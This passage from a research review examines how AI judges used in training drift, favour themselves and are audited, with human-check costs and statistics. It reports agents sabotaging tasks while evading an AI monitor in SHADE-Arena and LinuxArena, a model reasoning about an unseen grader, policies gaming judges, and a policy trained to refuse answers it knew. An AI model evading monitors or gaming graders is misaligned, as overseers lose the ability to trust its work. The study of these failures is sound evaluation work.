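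A version trained on machine-written dilemmas reproduced most of this style at nearly full strength, so the novels weren't its source. But the reward doesn't explain every change. Bullet points became more common even though the judge slightly disfavoured them. Answers also grew from 780 words to 1,078, although the length penalty had cancelled the judge's preference for long answers. The penalty compared each answer only with the other seven in its group, so it couldn't stop all eight from growing together.

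The team then tested the model on three outside benchmarks:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is hedged or indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story (sycophancy) | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
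| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and more consistent, but its judgement didn't improve. The fables are the clearest evidence because they come with reference answers. The framing result is less certain because the model scored its own replies. The larger Gemma model's scores for the same replies gave an acceptance rate of 54.3% before training and 58.6% after. Acceptance rose by both models' scores, but their estimates of how common it is differ.

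Putting four worked examples in the original model's prompt made it more consistent without any training. Verdict changes fell to 2.1%, or to 4.3% when the examples were chosen at random. The examples that worked best also raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict accepts the premise in the prompt because that is the easiest way to reach one, but they haven't tested this explanation.

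The researchers ran each version of the training only once, and never with a fixed judge, so we can't tell whether self-judging caused the changes or whether any judge of argument quality would have done the same. They also didn't ask people to rate the trained model's arguments. People may like "must" and "should" as much as the judge does, in which case this is a shared preference and not a judge's taste in the sense used here.

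### What the validation missed

After training, the team reran the judge on the same 15,000 human-rated pairs. On the 6,433 pairs that it resolved both times, it agreed with the human raters 82.4% of the time before training and 82.2% after. A developer looking only at those figures would conclude that the judge was as accurate as before.

But the judge now left 47.3% of all pairs unresolved, up from 33.5%. Before training, it picked the human winner in both orders on about 52% of all pairs. After training, that share was at most 45%, even if the judge was right about every pair it newly resolved. The training made the model's moral verdicts more stable but its verdicts as a judge less stable, and a check that leaves out unresolved pairs doesn't show this.

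The validation was also misleading about which quality the judge rewarded most. On the human-written arguments, the judge's overall verdict matched its rhetoric verdict 93.7% of the time, its dialectic verdict 90.0% and its logic verdict 82.4%. This suggested that it mainly rewarded persuasive language, which would have been a bad sign, because its rhetoric verdicts predicted people's preferences least well. But on the policy's own arguments, the reward followed dialectic most closely (average rank correlation 0.94), then logic (0.68) and rhetoric (0.53).

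Part of the confusion came from how the team counted matches. Most mismatches were pairs where the judge had no stable verdict on the aspect in question, which rarely happened for rhetoric. Outright contradictions were rarer for dialectic (0.1%) than for rhetoric (1.1%). Still, the team could learn what the judge would reward in the policy's arguments only from those arguments themselves. The surprise was fairly pleasant in this case, but a developer can't count on that.

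### Which preferences carry over to new questions?

The DeepMind study can't show cause and effect for any single preference, because it didn't control the judge's preferences. Yue and Vance (2026) controlled them in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* by manually editing verdicts in some of their 814 training runs. Their policies answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

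In one set of runs, the judge accepted only answers that it rated more than 98% likely to be right. The policy, Llama 3.1 8B, correctly answered twelve training questions, out of 750, about the capitals of former states such as the Roman Republic, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. The researchers then tested the trained policy on 187 capitals of former states that it had known before training and that had not appeared in the training questions. It refused to name 98% of them, but still named nearly all present-day capitals. It hadn't forgotten the capitals it refused to name. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of them right.

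Strictness alone explains some of this, since the policy lost half of the former capitals when random rejections led to equally frequent refusals. But the twelve verdicts also had a large effect. With a more lenient judge, the policy refused 5% of the former capitals when the researchers changed all twelve verdicts to "accept", and 90% when they changed them all to "reject". Neither overall accuracy nor the overall refusal rate was unusual.

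Verdicts on individual answers hardly carried over to new questions. Yue and Vance built a grader that rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new questions, the rate expected by chance. The policy had memorised which wrong answers were rewarded. But a reward for long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs that tested it. A judge's preference seems to carry over when the policy can apply it to any question, as with the style bonus in the section on agreement. The answers were short and factual, and came from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for essays or advice.

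A judge's preference can spread to another model even when the answers being judged have nothing to do with it. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B continue lists of numbers, while another copy, told that it loved cats, lions or pandas, supplied the preferences. Training on those preferences moved the first copy towards the chosen animal, and in some cases a second round strengthened the effect. However, the team scored each list by how much the instruction to love the animal changed the likelihood the judge assigned to it. This removed other influences on the judge's preferences and left almost pure bias.

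Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used the judge's whole score instead, which is closer to normal training. They found a small effect in 17 of 48 settings. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and in several settings the animal the model actually named hardly changed. They detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family, which is another reason to choose an unrelated judge.

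### Models that revise and reward themselves

An earlier paper, *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), found that a model's ratings of its own writing can rise while the writing gets no better. Models translated text, then criticised and revised their own translations ten times. A graduate student rated a sample of the Yoruba-to-English translations on a scale with a range of 25 points. Compared with the student's ratings, GPT-4 overrated its first translations by 8.1 points and its final ones by 14.6. Gemini's error grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points. The student's ratings showed no measurable improvement in quality, although an automatic measure found the later versions more fluent.

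In one example, the original sentence was about mice that were no longer diabetic, but GPT-4 translated it as healthy rats developing diabetes. Two revisions changed the wording but kept the mistake. The score GPT-4 gave its translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

The procedure would inflate scores even if self-preference weren't growing, because the model kept a revision only when it scored that revision higher. The score could therefore never fall, and if quality stayed the same, the gap between the two had to grow. The revisions did improve when the feedback came from a tool that could see a correct translation. Xu and colleagues also found that the error grew when a model picked its favourite from more samples. For Llama 2 7B, it rose from 8.8 points with one sample to 20.9 with 32, though lucky errors could account for part of that increase, as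 in the best-of-100 calculation. Neither experiment involved any training.

In self-rewarding training, a model judges its own answers and is trained on the results. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama 2 70B and a few thousand examples based on human-written data. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt, scored them out of 5, and was trained to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. One of the five points was for answers "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", so the reward favoured that style from the start.

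After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The scores it gave also agreed better with human rankings, but it did not improve at mathematics or logic. A follow-up, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), also trained the model to judge its own verdicts and tracked agreement with people for longer. Agreement rose from 57.7% in the first iteration to 66.6% in the second, then fell to 63.0% by the fourth. Under ordinary self-rewarding, agreement peaked at 64.1% in the second iteration and ended at 61.5%, lower than in the first.

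### What does the theory of self-rewarding guarantee?

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical account of why self-rewarding training succeeds. In their version, the reward for an answer is the log of the probability the model gives it, rather than a score the model writes, so answers that are already more probable get higher rewards.

The main theorem limits how often the final model lacks confidence in its own favourite answer. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which it gives its most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

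(1 / (γδ√n)) × (1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)).

Here n is the number of answer pairs per round, T is the number of rounds, and c is the lowest probability the model assigns to its most likely answer on any prompt in any round. γ measures the smallest lead of that answer over the second most likely one. The starting model's uncertainty, κ₀, is the average of 1 divided by the probability of its most likely answer. As n grows, the bound approaches zero, so the model ends up confident on almost every prompt.

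The formula doesn't account for whether the answer is right or whether people like it. Suppose a model gives Sydney a 60% chance of being Australia's capital and Canberra 40%. Training with this reward raises each probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales them to add up to 100%. If the power is 2, Sydney rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. The training has worked as the theorem guarantees, but the model is now confident in a wrong answer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't train the model toward any outside preference.

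They also conclude that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially with more rounds, since T appears only in the second term. But c also covers the starting model, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c and the second term is never larger than the first. Extra rounds can therefore at most halve the bound, and a very unsure starting model still weakens the guarantee through c.

Greater confidence does help if the model's most common answers are usually right. Yue and Vance tested a similar reward, which favoured the answer that at least 20 of the model's 32 original attempts agreed on, or "I don't know" when no answer reached that threshold. On average, this worked almost as well as training with an answer key, and the trained models declined only about a tenth of the questions about former capitals that they could answer correctly. It did worse with Qwen2.5-7B on one set of trivia questions,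 where the model was so overconfident that 29 of 32 attempts had to agree before its answer was right even half the time. Developers need some labelled answers to detect such overconfidence.

### What do people think of the trained models?

The best evidence in favour of AI feedback comes from human comparisons of the finished models. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google team trained small models with either AI or human feedback, and raters ranked their answers. The raters preferred the AI-feedback model in 50% of comparisons on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, neither clearly different from an even split. After the team adjusted for length, the figures were 47% and 50%. In a separate test, raters judged 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback model and 64% for the model before either kind of feedback. They judged only whether an answer was harmful,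 so an evasive answer could pass as easily as a useful one.

A model trained on its own judgments can also improve in ways beyond a more confident style. When the team trained a model for helpful dialogue with the original model as the judge, people preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time.

Human raters also have tastes, such as a preference for longer summaries. They preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to the original model's 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model's 73% of the time. Adjusting for length lowered these figures to 59% and 61%, so about half of each model's lead came from longer summaries.

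The Google study also suggests that a reward model's agreement with people on old answers is a poor guide to how good the trained policy will be. One reward model trained on AI labels matched human preferences 77.9% of the time and another 74.2%, but people preferred the policy trained with the less accurate one in 59% of comparisons. But this is only one pair of policies. The team also limited how far the policies could move from their starting point and chose the final versions partly by reading examples, so the study offers little evidence about longer training without such checks. A recent review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), still accepts that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue, but warns that a judge's bias can distort what the policy learns.

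*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also found a real gain. In a blind comparison of a trained policy with the original model, the majority of human raters preferred the trained policy on 50.7% of prompts and the original on 8.7%, with the rest tied. The majority of four AI judges preferred the trained policy on 63.3% and the original on 13.3%. If a tie counts as half a win, the trained policy scored 71% with people and 75% with the AI judges, only 4 points higher. The raters weren't experts and the test was small, but the DeepMind study has no comparison of this kind.

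### Improvement, style and loss

A judge's score can rise for three reasons that call for different responses. One is that the answers really improved, as they did for the Google model that people preferred to its earlier version. A developer should want more of this improvement, even if the judge and the policy are the same model.

The style may also have changed without making the answers better or worse for people. In the Google study, the AI-feedback model wrote some run-on sentences and ended several summaries with the stock question "How do I get over this?", while the human-feedback model sometimes invented details. Overall, raters liked the two models' summaries equally. Such a change is mostly harmless, but a developer who takes the higher score as progress is mistaken.

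In the third case, people lose something they value. The clearest example is the policy that stopped naming former capitals, because it retained the answers and its judge's feedback had trained it not to give them. Another is the DeepMind model's drop in accuracy on fables, though it was only about 3 points.

One training run can produce all three, and some changes are hard to classify. For example, the DeepMind model hedged its advice much less often after training. Someone with a simple problem might welcome a direct answer, but hedged advice might be better for someone who has told only their own side of a quarrel. The benchmark scores all indirectness as a fault, and no one has asked the people who would receive the advice.

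## What do AI developers check and report?

AI developers publish tests of whether their judges favour their own models and how often those judges agree with other models or with people. These tests seldom show how a judge performs after a model has been trained to score well with it. The closest evidence comes from security tests at Anthropic, in which a Claude model has to spot sabotage by an agent instructed to hide it.

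### Does Claude favour transcripts labelled as Claude's?

Anthropic often has Claude models review transcripts of other Claude models' behaviour, including in the safety tests it runs before a release. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an April report on that model's abilities and risks, the company considers whether a Claude judge might go easy on a fellow Claude model. It tests for this as follows:

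1. A small model works through tasks as an agent. In some transcripts it does something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user.
2. The Claude model being tested scores how safe the behaviour was, on a ten-point scale.
3. The instructions sometimes attribute the transcript to Claude and sometimes to another company's model.
4. The difference between the average scores under the two labels is the bias.

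There are four variants, because Anthropic may or may not remind the judge that it is Claude, and may or may not let it reason before scoring. These are the results from three system cards:

| Judge | Extra points for the "Claude" label, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially with the reminder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Under 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of the four variants |
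| Claude Mythos Preview (an earlier version) | Under 0.1, not clearly different from zero |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Up to 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None measurable |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.1 |

The test measures only the effect of the label. Suppose a judge's score is q + t + c, where q is the score the behaviour deserves, t is what the judge adds because it likes the text, and c is what it adds for the "Claude" label. The text is the same under both labels, so the test gives

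(q + t + c) − (q + t) = c.

If a Claude judge gave every Claude transcript two extra points for style, the result would still be zero. Anthropic also used a small model that was different from all the judges, so that no judge could recognise its own work.

Anthropic has nevertheless cited this test to play down a different bias. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, reports an evaluation in which Opus 4.7 scored four Claude models on how well they followed the company's written principles. Opus 4.8 came first, or statistically tied for first, on all 15 measures. Anthropic acknowledged that a model that reasons like its grader may score well for that reason alone, but cited the label test as a reason to think that the grader's biases weren't a large factor.

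All four models were Claude models, so a preference for the Claude label would have helped them equally. The ranking could still have changed if one model's text resembled the judge's more than the others' did, and the label test can't detect that. The ranking is more reassuring because Opus 4.7 didn't put its own answers clearly ahead on any measure, though this doesn't rule out that it favoured its successor.

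The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford has criticized this reliance on Claude judges. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, he was concerned that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models had done so much of the evaluation of Opus 4.6. He added that Anthropic, short of time, had also used the model to debug the software that tested it.

### How does a judge do when an agent tries to get past it?

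In SHADE-Arena, an agent gets a long, ordinary task and a harmful side task, with instructions to complete both without arousing suspicion. A second model, the monitor, reads the transcript and scores how suspicious it looks. The stealth rate is the share of attempts in which the agent completes the side task and the monitor's score stays below a threshold. The monitor is an AI judge, so each attempt counted in the stealth rate is a bad output that an AI judge accepted.

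In April, Mythos Preview had a stealth rate of about 4–5% against a monitor built on Opus 4.6 that could read the agent's reasoning. Anthropic thought prompting could not raise the rate much further. For its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic upgraded the monitor to Opus 4.8 and searched automatically for the instructions that gave agents the highest stealth rates. Mythos Preview then reached about 16–17%, as did Mythos 5.1.

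The error rate more than tripled, even with a newer monitor. The comparison isn't controlled, because two things changed at once and Anthropic reported results only for the best-scoring instructions for each model. Still, the error rate measured before anyone had optimised against the judge was a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

The same card has results from LinuxArena, a similar test on real Linux machines. Mythos 5.1's stealth rate there was highest, at about 22%, when extended reasoning was off and it was instructed to write one short sentence per turn. It completed the side task in about half of those attempts, so the monitor missed roughly four in ten completed acts of sabotage.

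These tests come closer than any label test to showing how a judge performs on outputs optimised against it. But the search changed only the agent's instructions. Training changes the model itself, so it could probably find more of what the judge overlooks. The agents were also explicitly told to deceive the monitor, whereas a policy trained on a judge's scores can drift towards exploiting what the judge overlooks without being told to.

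Human review of Claude judges can also overlook the cases a judge missed, which are the errors that matter most here. For the Mythos Preview card, Sonnet 4.6 checked 1,000 transcripts for signs of a model deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. A researcher then read the twenty or so with the highest scores and found one possible case. That review shows how often the judge raised a false alarm, but not how many cases it missed among the other 980 or so.

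Anthropic has also seen models in training reason about how they will be graded. When an early version of Opus 4.8 was asked to add a post to a scheduling tool, its reasoning included whether "the grader" would check for a hashtag, though nobody had told it there was a grader. Anthropic judged that such reasoning had only modest effects on behaviour. The example shows that a model can tailor its work to an imagined grader, but it doesn't show whether the grader was a language model or whether the work got worse.

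### What happens when another company's model grades the answers?

Anthropic tests political even-handedness by giving a model pairs of requests from opposing political sides and checking whether both get equally good help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the responses. For the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, OpenAI's GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts.

The biggest gap between the two judges' results was for Meta's Llama 4. Claude failed pairs in which one answer was polite but empty, or in which one side got a better-argued case than the other, while GPT-5 sometimes passed them. Claude's standard sounds closer to what even-handedness should mean, but Claude may have learned it in training, since Anthropic trains Claude on traits meant to make it even-handed. A model from another company could then lose points for not sharing Claude's idea of a good answer. Human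 ratings of the disputed pairs would help settle this.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed with each other 85% of the time. It concludes that the models were more consistent than people, but neither figure measures how often Claude agreed with people. Two models can also agree because they share the same preferences. For a separate measure, whether answers acknowledge opposing views, Anthropic adjusted Claude's threshold to match GPT-5 better, so their agreement on that measure partly reflects the adjustment.

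The re-grading shows whether a result depends on using a Claude model as the judge, which few developers' tests check. But it doesn't show whether either judge would detect a model that had learned only to appear even-handed to both.

### Claude's estimate of Claude's share of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reviewed internal records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. At the level called "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. One level down, AI does large parts of the task under close human direction.

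Anthropic's own models did the rating. The company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

A constant error can't explain the whole rise. If the judge had wrongly credited Claude with leading 10% of all other work, the February figure would have been at least 10%. But the work has changed since then. Over 90% of it is now at one of those two levels, so at least 64% is just below the line. Suppose the judge wrongly moves one in ten of the cases just below the line up a level and makes no other mistakes. The true share x then satisfies

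x + 0.1 × (90 − x) = 26,

which makes it about 19%. The trend would still be steep, but the level would be noticeably lower. The judge could equally be too strict, in which case 26% is an underestimate.

This judge classifies records of work and doesn't grade the answers of a policy in training, so the estimate can't show how drift affects a judge. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in independent evaluators, with access to internal data, to monitor such figures. They could check the estimate by rating a sample of the records themselves.

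### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI reported that its GDPval grader agreed less well with experts on capable OpenAI models, a weakness that an overall agreement figure would hide. The result doesn't show whether the cause was self-preference, the difficulty of choosing between good answers, or training on a related judge's scores.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias, and that GPT-5 models are about 30% less biased than the company's earlier ones. Both estimates depend on how well the method detects bias. If it caught only one biased response in ten, a true rate of 0.1% would be measured as 0.01%. The 30% improvement would be misleading if the newer models' remaining bias were harder to detect.

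Google has published advice on auditing judges, which Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, summarises. Google warns that judges may overrate their own outputs and those of related models, and recommends three checks:

- Score the same output several times. Large swings suggest that the scoring instructions are ambiguous.
- Compare the judge with human experts, using agreement corrected for chance.
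- Use several judges, either by giving each a single criterion or by having at least two different models score the same output.

Correcting agreement for chance reveals when a judge is too lenient. If 95 of 100 answers are good and the judge accepts all 100, it agrees with people 95% of the time, but its corrected agreement is zero. But the correction doesn't make the sample more representative of the answers a policy will write after training.

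The advice to use several judges is less safe for training. Google suggests that comparing models can reveal a decline in evaluation quality without immediate human review. This works when only one judge is wrong, but it misses errors that the judges share, and the judges in Zhou's maths experiment often accepted the same wrong answers.

Google's guidance is advice to other developers, so it isn't evidence about the judges that Google uses to train Gemini. Experiments by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind and by Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale measured how judges evaluate outputs from models trained against them, but not for released models.

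### When a coding agent picks the judge

Companies that use AI may end up with a related judge without choosing one. *The Quiet Bundling*, from the Free Systems newsletter, describes a test of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.3). Each agent designed evaluation systems for 30 scenarios, such as certifying an election or ruling on a contract dispute, and chose the AI models that would act as judges. Each agent handled every scenario five times with each of four versions of the instructions, for a total of 1,200 runs.

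When the instructions named no candidates, both agents almost always appointed their own model. When the instructions recommended a competitor's model, Codex usually switched, but Claude Code still appointed Claude 92% of the time. That figure fell to 7% when the researchers ran the same model, Opus 4.6, without the Claude Code software.

The repeats aren't independent, so the effective sample is smaller than 1,200, but the gap between 92% and 7% is too large for that to matter much. The software, or the instructions that come with it, clearly caused the gap. The researchers suggest that it pushes the model towards Claude in general, which is plausible but untested for this task. An agent might also pick its own company's model simply because its tools are set up for that model.

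A separate part of the study found that neither agent gave meaningfully higher grades to code labelled as its own company's. An agent can therefore pass this test and still choose its own model as the judge when it sets up an evaluation. If the agent also wrote the work being evaluated, the judge would share the agent's blind spots.

### What the published record leaves out

Anthropic's system cards state that paid workers help to improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". So people still compare answers, but the description of this work omits how many answers they compare, how often the company collects new ratings, and whether the ratings cover answers from late in training. The descriptions of training also don't identify the judges that supplied rewards, so a reader can't tell whether Opus 4.7, which graded Opus 4.8 on the company's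 principles, had also helped to train it.

A developer that doesn't report these checks may still run them. It could collect new human ratings every week and keep them private because they would reveal a good deal about how it trains its models. It could also have validated a judge once and relied on it ever since, and the published figures don't show which.

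## Which checks break the circle, and what do they cost?

Fresh human ratings of the trained model's own answers break the circle, and a check for a large fault can cost as little as $34. Most remedies for self-preference don't provide this evidence. They can make a judge compare models more fairly, which helps with rankings, but a model trained on the judge's feedback can still learn to exploit its remaining biases.

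### Hiding the author, rewording and instructing

The easiest remedy is to keep authors' names out of the judge's prompt, which takes no extra work. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, labelling a set of story ideas as the judge's own raised their score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. Names don't always make the bias worse, though. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which large models favoured themselves less when they saw the real names, while small models favoured themselves more. Most evaluations already hide the names, so this remedy offers little further improvement.

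Rewording the answers removes some of the clues in the text about which model wrote them, and it roughly halved the preference leakage that Li and colleagues measured for one pair of judges. But the rewording model can add or fix mistakes, and style is sometimes part of what people value, as in advice to a frightened patient. Li and colleagues' study also predates the control for poor judging, in which Roytburg and colleagues swapped in another model's equally unsuccessful answer.

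Telling a judge to ignore where an answer came from is probably weaker still. A judge may favour familiar text without knowing who wrote it, in which case it has nothing to ignore. Judges also follow such instructions unreliably, as Zhou found when telling a judge to solve each problem itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* calls rubric text "advice" that the judge may weight, dilute or ignore.

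Changing the judge's task has better support. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on one criterion at a time instead of overall, and self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. A reduction of that size would lower the self-preference of LongCat, the most biased judge in their study, from 30.7 points to about 21. They didn't use Roytburg and colleagues' control, but they compared answers of roughly equal quality, which serves a similar purpose if the two models that scored the answers were right.

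Another approach, activation steering, adds a fixed pattern to the judge's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, to make it favour itself less. Pombal and colleagues suggest it as a possible remedy and cite a 2025 test by Roytburg's group. That test, too, came before the group's control for poor judging. A judge steered to pick its own answers less often could look fairer while rejecting more of its own good answers, so a developer would have to measure how often it wrongly picks its own answers and how often it wrongly rejects them. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which outside users of closed models don't have.

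### Pulling judges towards a consensus

UDA, short for Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, uses no human labels. It builds on Elo ratings, which come from chess. After each comparison, a model's rating changes by

K × (r − p),

where r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, p is the chance of winning that the current ratings predict, and K sets how far one result can move the rating. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to adjust K and soften r for each comparison. The network sees numerical summaries of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt, so it can detect when the judge is picking the answer most like its own. Its training target is the average of all the judges' ratings.

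Ten models wrote answers, then judged their own and one another's. Before the adjustment, judges rated themselves from 21% below to 56% above the average rating from the other judges. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above. On 100 new prompts, the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

The network was trained to pull judges together, so the narrower range was almost bound to happen. The higher correlation with human judgments is better evidence, although simple averaging might have produced some of that gain. UDA predates the control for poor judging, and it treats any disagreement with the other judges as bias, even when the dissenting judge is right.

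Suppose one judge scores a model accurately and two others overrate it by 30 points. Moving all three scores to the average leaves each 20 points too high, so the total error is still 60 and the accurate judge is now wrong. If the errors were −30, 0 and 30, averaging would cancel them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA could reinforce a bias that most of the judges share.

### Another family's judge, or a panel

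A judge from another model family avoids the most direct form of self-preference, usually at no extra cost. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own Python programs in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, its scores were 6.5 points too high on a 100-point scale even after calibration, with unit tests as the reference. Changing the judge doesn't remove mistakes that models from different families share.

A panel combines judges from several model families. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges, each from a different developer, and recalculated each judge's self-preference ratio from the panel's verdicts.

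| Panel member | Code, judging alone | Code, panel | IFEval, judging alone | IFEval, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

On code, the ratio fell clearly for every panel member except Qwen. On IFEval, chance could explain each individual change. Pombal and colleagues conclude that panels reduce self-preference but don't eliminate it.

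The panel's remaining ratio of 4.18 for GPT-5 is more likely to come mostly from failures that several judges miss than from self-preference. GPT-5 has one vote in five, so the panel passes a failed test only if at least two other developers' models also accept it. Likewise, the panel's ratio of 0.41 for Gemma doesn't necessarily show bias against Gemma, whose failures may be easy to spot. The panel results also lack Roytburg and colleagues' question-by-question control.

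Pombal and colleagues also conclude that a panel's accuracy matters most and its mix of model families matters less. Their analysis of 2,497 possible panels doesn't support this, because it predicts the average self-preference of the members when each judges alone, not the self-preference of the panel as a whole. That average was higher when the members were more accurate.

Disagreement within a panel can also flag doubtful criteria. Self-preference on IFEval fell when the team dropped criteria on which the judges often disagreed, but dropping them makes the test easier and leaves in any mistakes the judges share. Five judges cost about five times as much as one, or around 15 cents an answer at three cents a verdict, which is reasonable for a fairer ranking. Zhou's three-family panel gave no protection when used as a training reward, because the policy learned to satisfy all three judges.

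### How many human ratings expose drift?

To test for drift, a developer can have the new model and its predecessor answer the same random sample of prompts, then ask people which answers they prefer. The raters shouldn't know which model wrote which answer or which one the judge chose. The developer should then report the signed gap, which is the new model's win rate under the judge minus its win rate under the human raters.

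A large gap takes few ratings to detect. Suppose the judge reports a win rate of j, based on so many pairs that chance hardly affects it, and the true human rate is h. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the number of human comparisons needed is about

n = [(1.96√(j(1 − j)) + 0.84√(h(1 − h))) / (j − h)]².

If the human figure is 50%, n is about 50 when the judge's figure is 69%, as in the style-bonus example, and about 780 when it is 55%.

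Prices vary far more than sample sizes. Yang and colleagues estimated that people would charge $5,000 to $7,500 to score the 2,000 answers in their study, which two AI judges scored for $77.81. The human price works out to $2.50 to $3.75 an answer, or $5 to $7.50 for a comparison of two answers. The table also uses the 2023 price of a crowd label from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* and the rough figure of $100 for a careful expert comparison.

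| Who compares the answers | Price per comparison | 50 comparisons | 780 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | $0.03 | $1.50 | $23 |
| Crowd rater | $0.67 | $34 | $523 |
| Rater at Yang and colleagues' estimate | $5.00–$7.50 | $250–$375 | $3,900–$5,850 |
| Expert | $100 or more | $5,000 or more | $78,000 or more |

These prices are for one rating per pair, so having three people rate each pair would triple them. The check also has to be repeated as the model changes. Fifty expert comparisons a week would cost at least $260,000 a year, while the same check with crowd raters would cost under $1,800.

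Fifty human ratings can reveal a large error in the judge's score but can't measure it precisely. If people prefer the new model in half of 50 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 64%. That rules out the judge's figure of 69%, but the new model could still be noticeably better or worse than the old one.

A developer can often use fewer ratings by comparing the judge's verdict with the human one on each pair. If the judge favours the new model in every disagreement, about 40 pairs are enough to detect the 19-point gap and about 160 to detect the 5-point gap, because six disagreements all on the same side would happen by chance only 3% of the time. Random disagreements increase the number of pairs needed. If the judge and people disagree on a fifth of all pairs, detecting a 5-point gap takes over 600 pairs.

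### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

Evaluators can also use the same human ratings to correct the judge's average score, by subtracting the judge's average error on the rated answers, as in the style-bonus example. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how precise it is.

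Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 1,000 answers from a new model. On another 100 answers chosen at random, people accept 70 and the judge accepts 82. The judge is 12 points too lenient on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 12 = 68%.

The uncertainty comes from both samples:

variance = p(1 − p)/n + (d − g²)/m.

Here p is the judge's acceptance rate, n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, m is the number that people graded too, d is the share of answers on which the judge and people disagree, and g is the signed gap. If they disagree on 16 of the 100 rated answers, the estimate's margin of error is about ±7.9 points. With the 100 human ratings alone, it would be ±9.0 points, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts narrow the margin about as much as 30 more human ratings would. A million verdicts would only narrow it to about ±7.5 points.

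A poor judge can even make the estimate worse. If the disagreement in the example were 30% with the same gap, the margin would be 10.8 points, wider than with no judge at all. A refined version called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = (human average) + λ × (judge's average on the unrated answers − judge's average on the rated ones).

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best weight depends on the data, and estimates of it are poor when the sample is very small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that prediction-powered methods can do worse than ordinary ones when there are very few labels, and its software doesn't report results based on fewer than 15.

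The answers people rate must be a random part of the sample, not just the ones the judge flagged. A developer can send people more of the uncertain cases, but then has to weight each rating to account for how likely that answer was to be chosen.

### Why old ratings stop working

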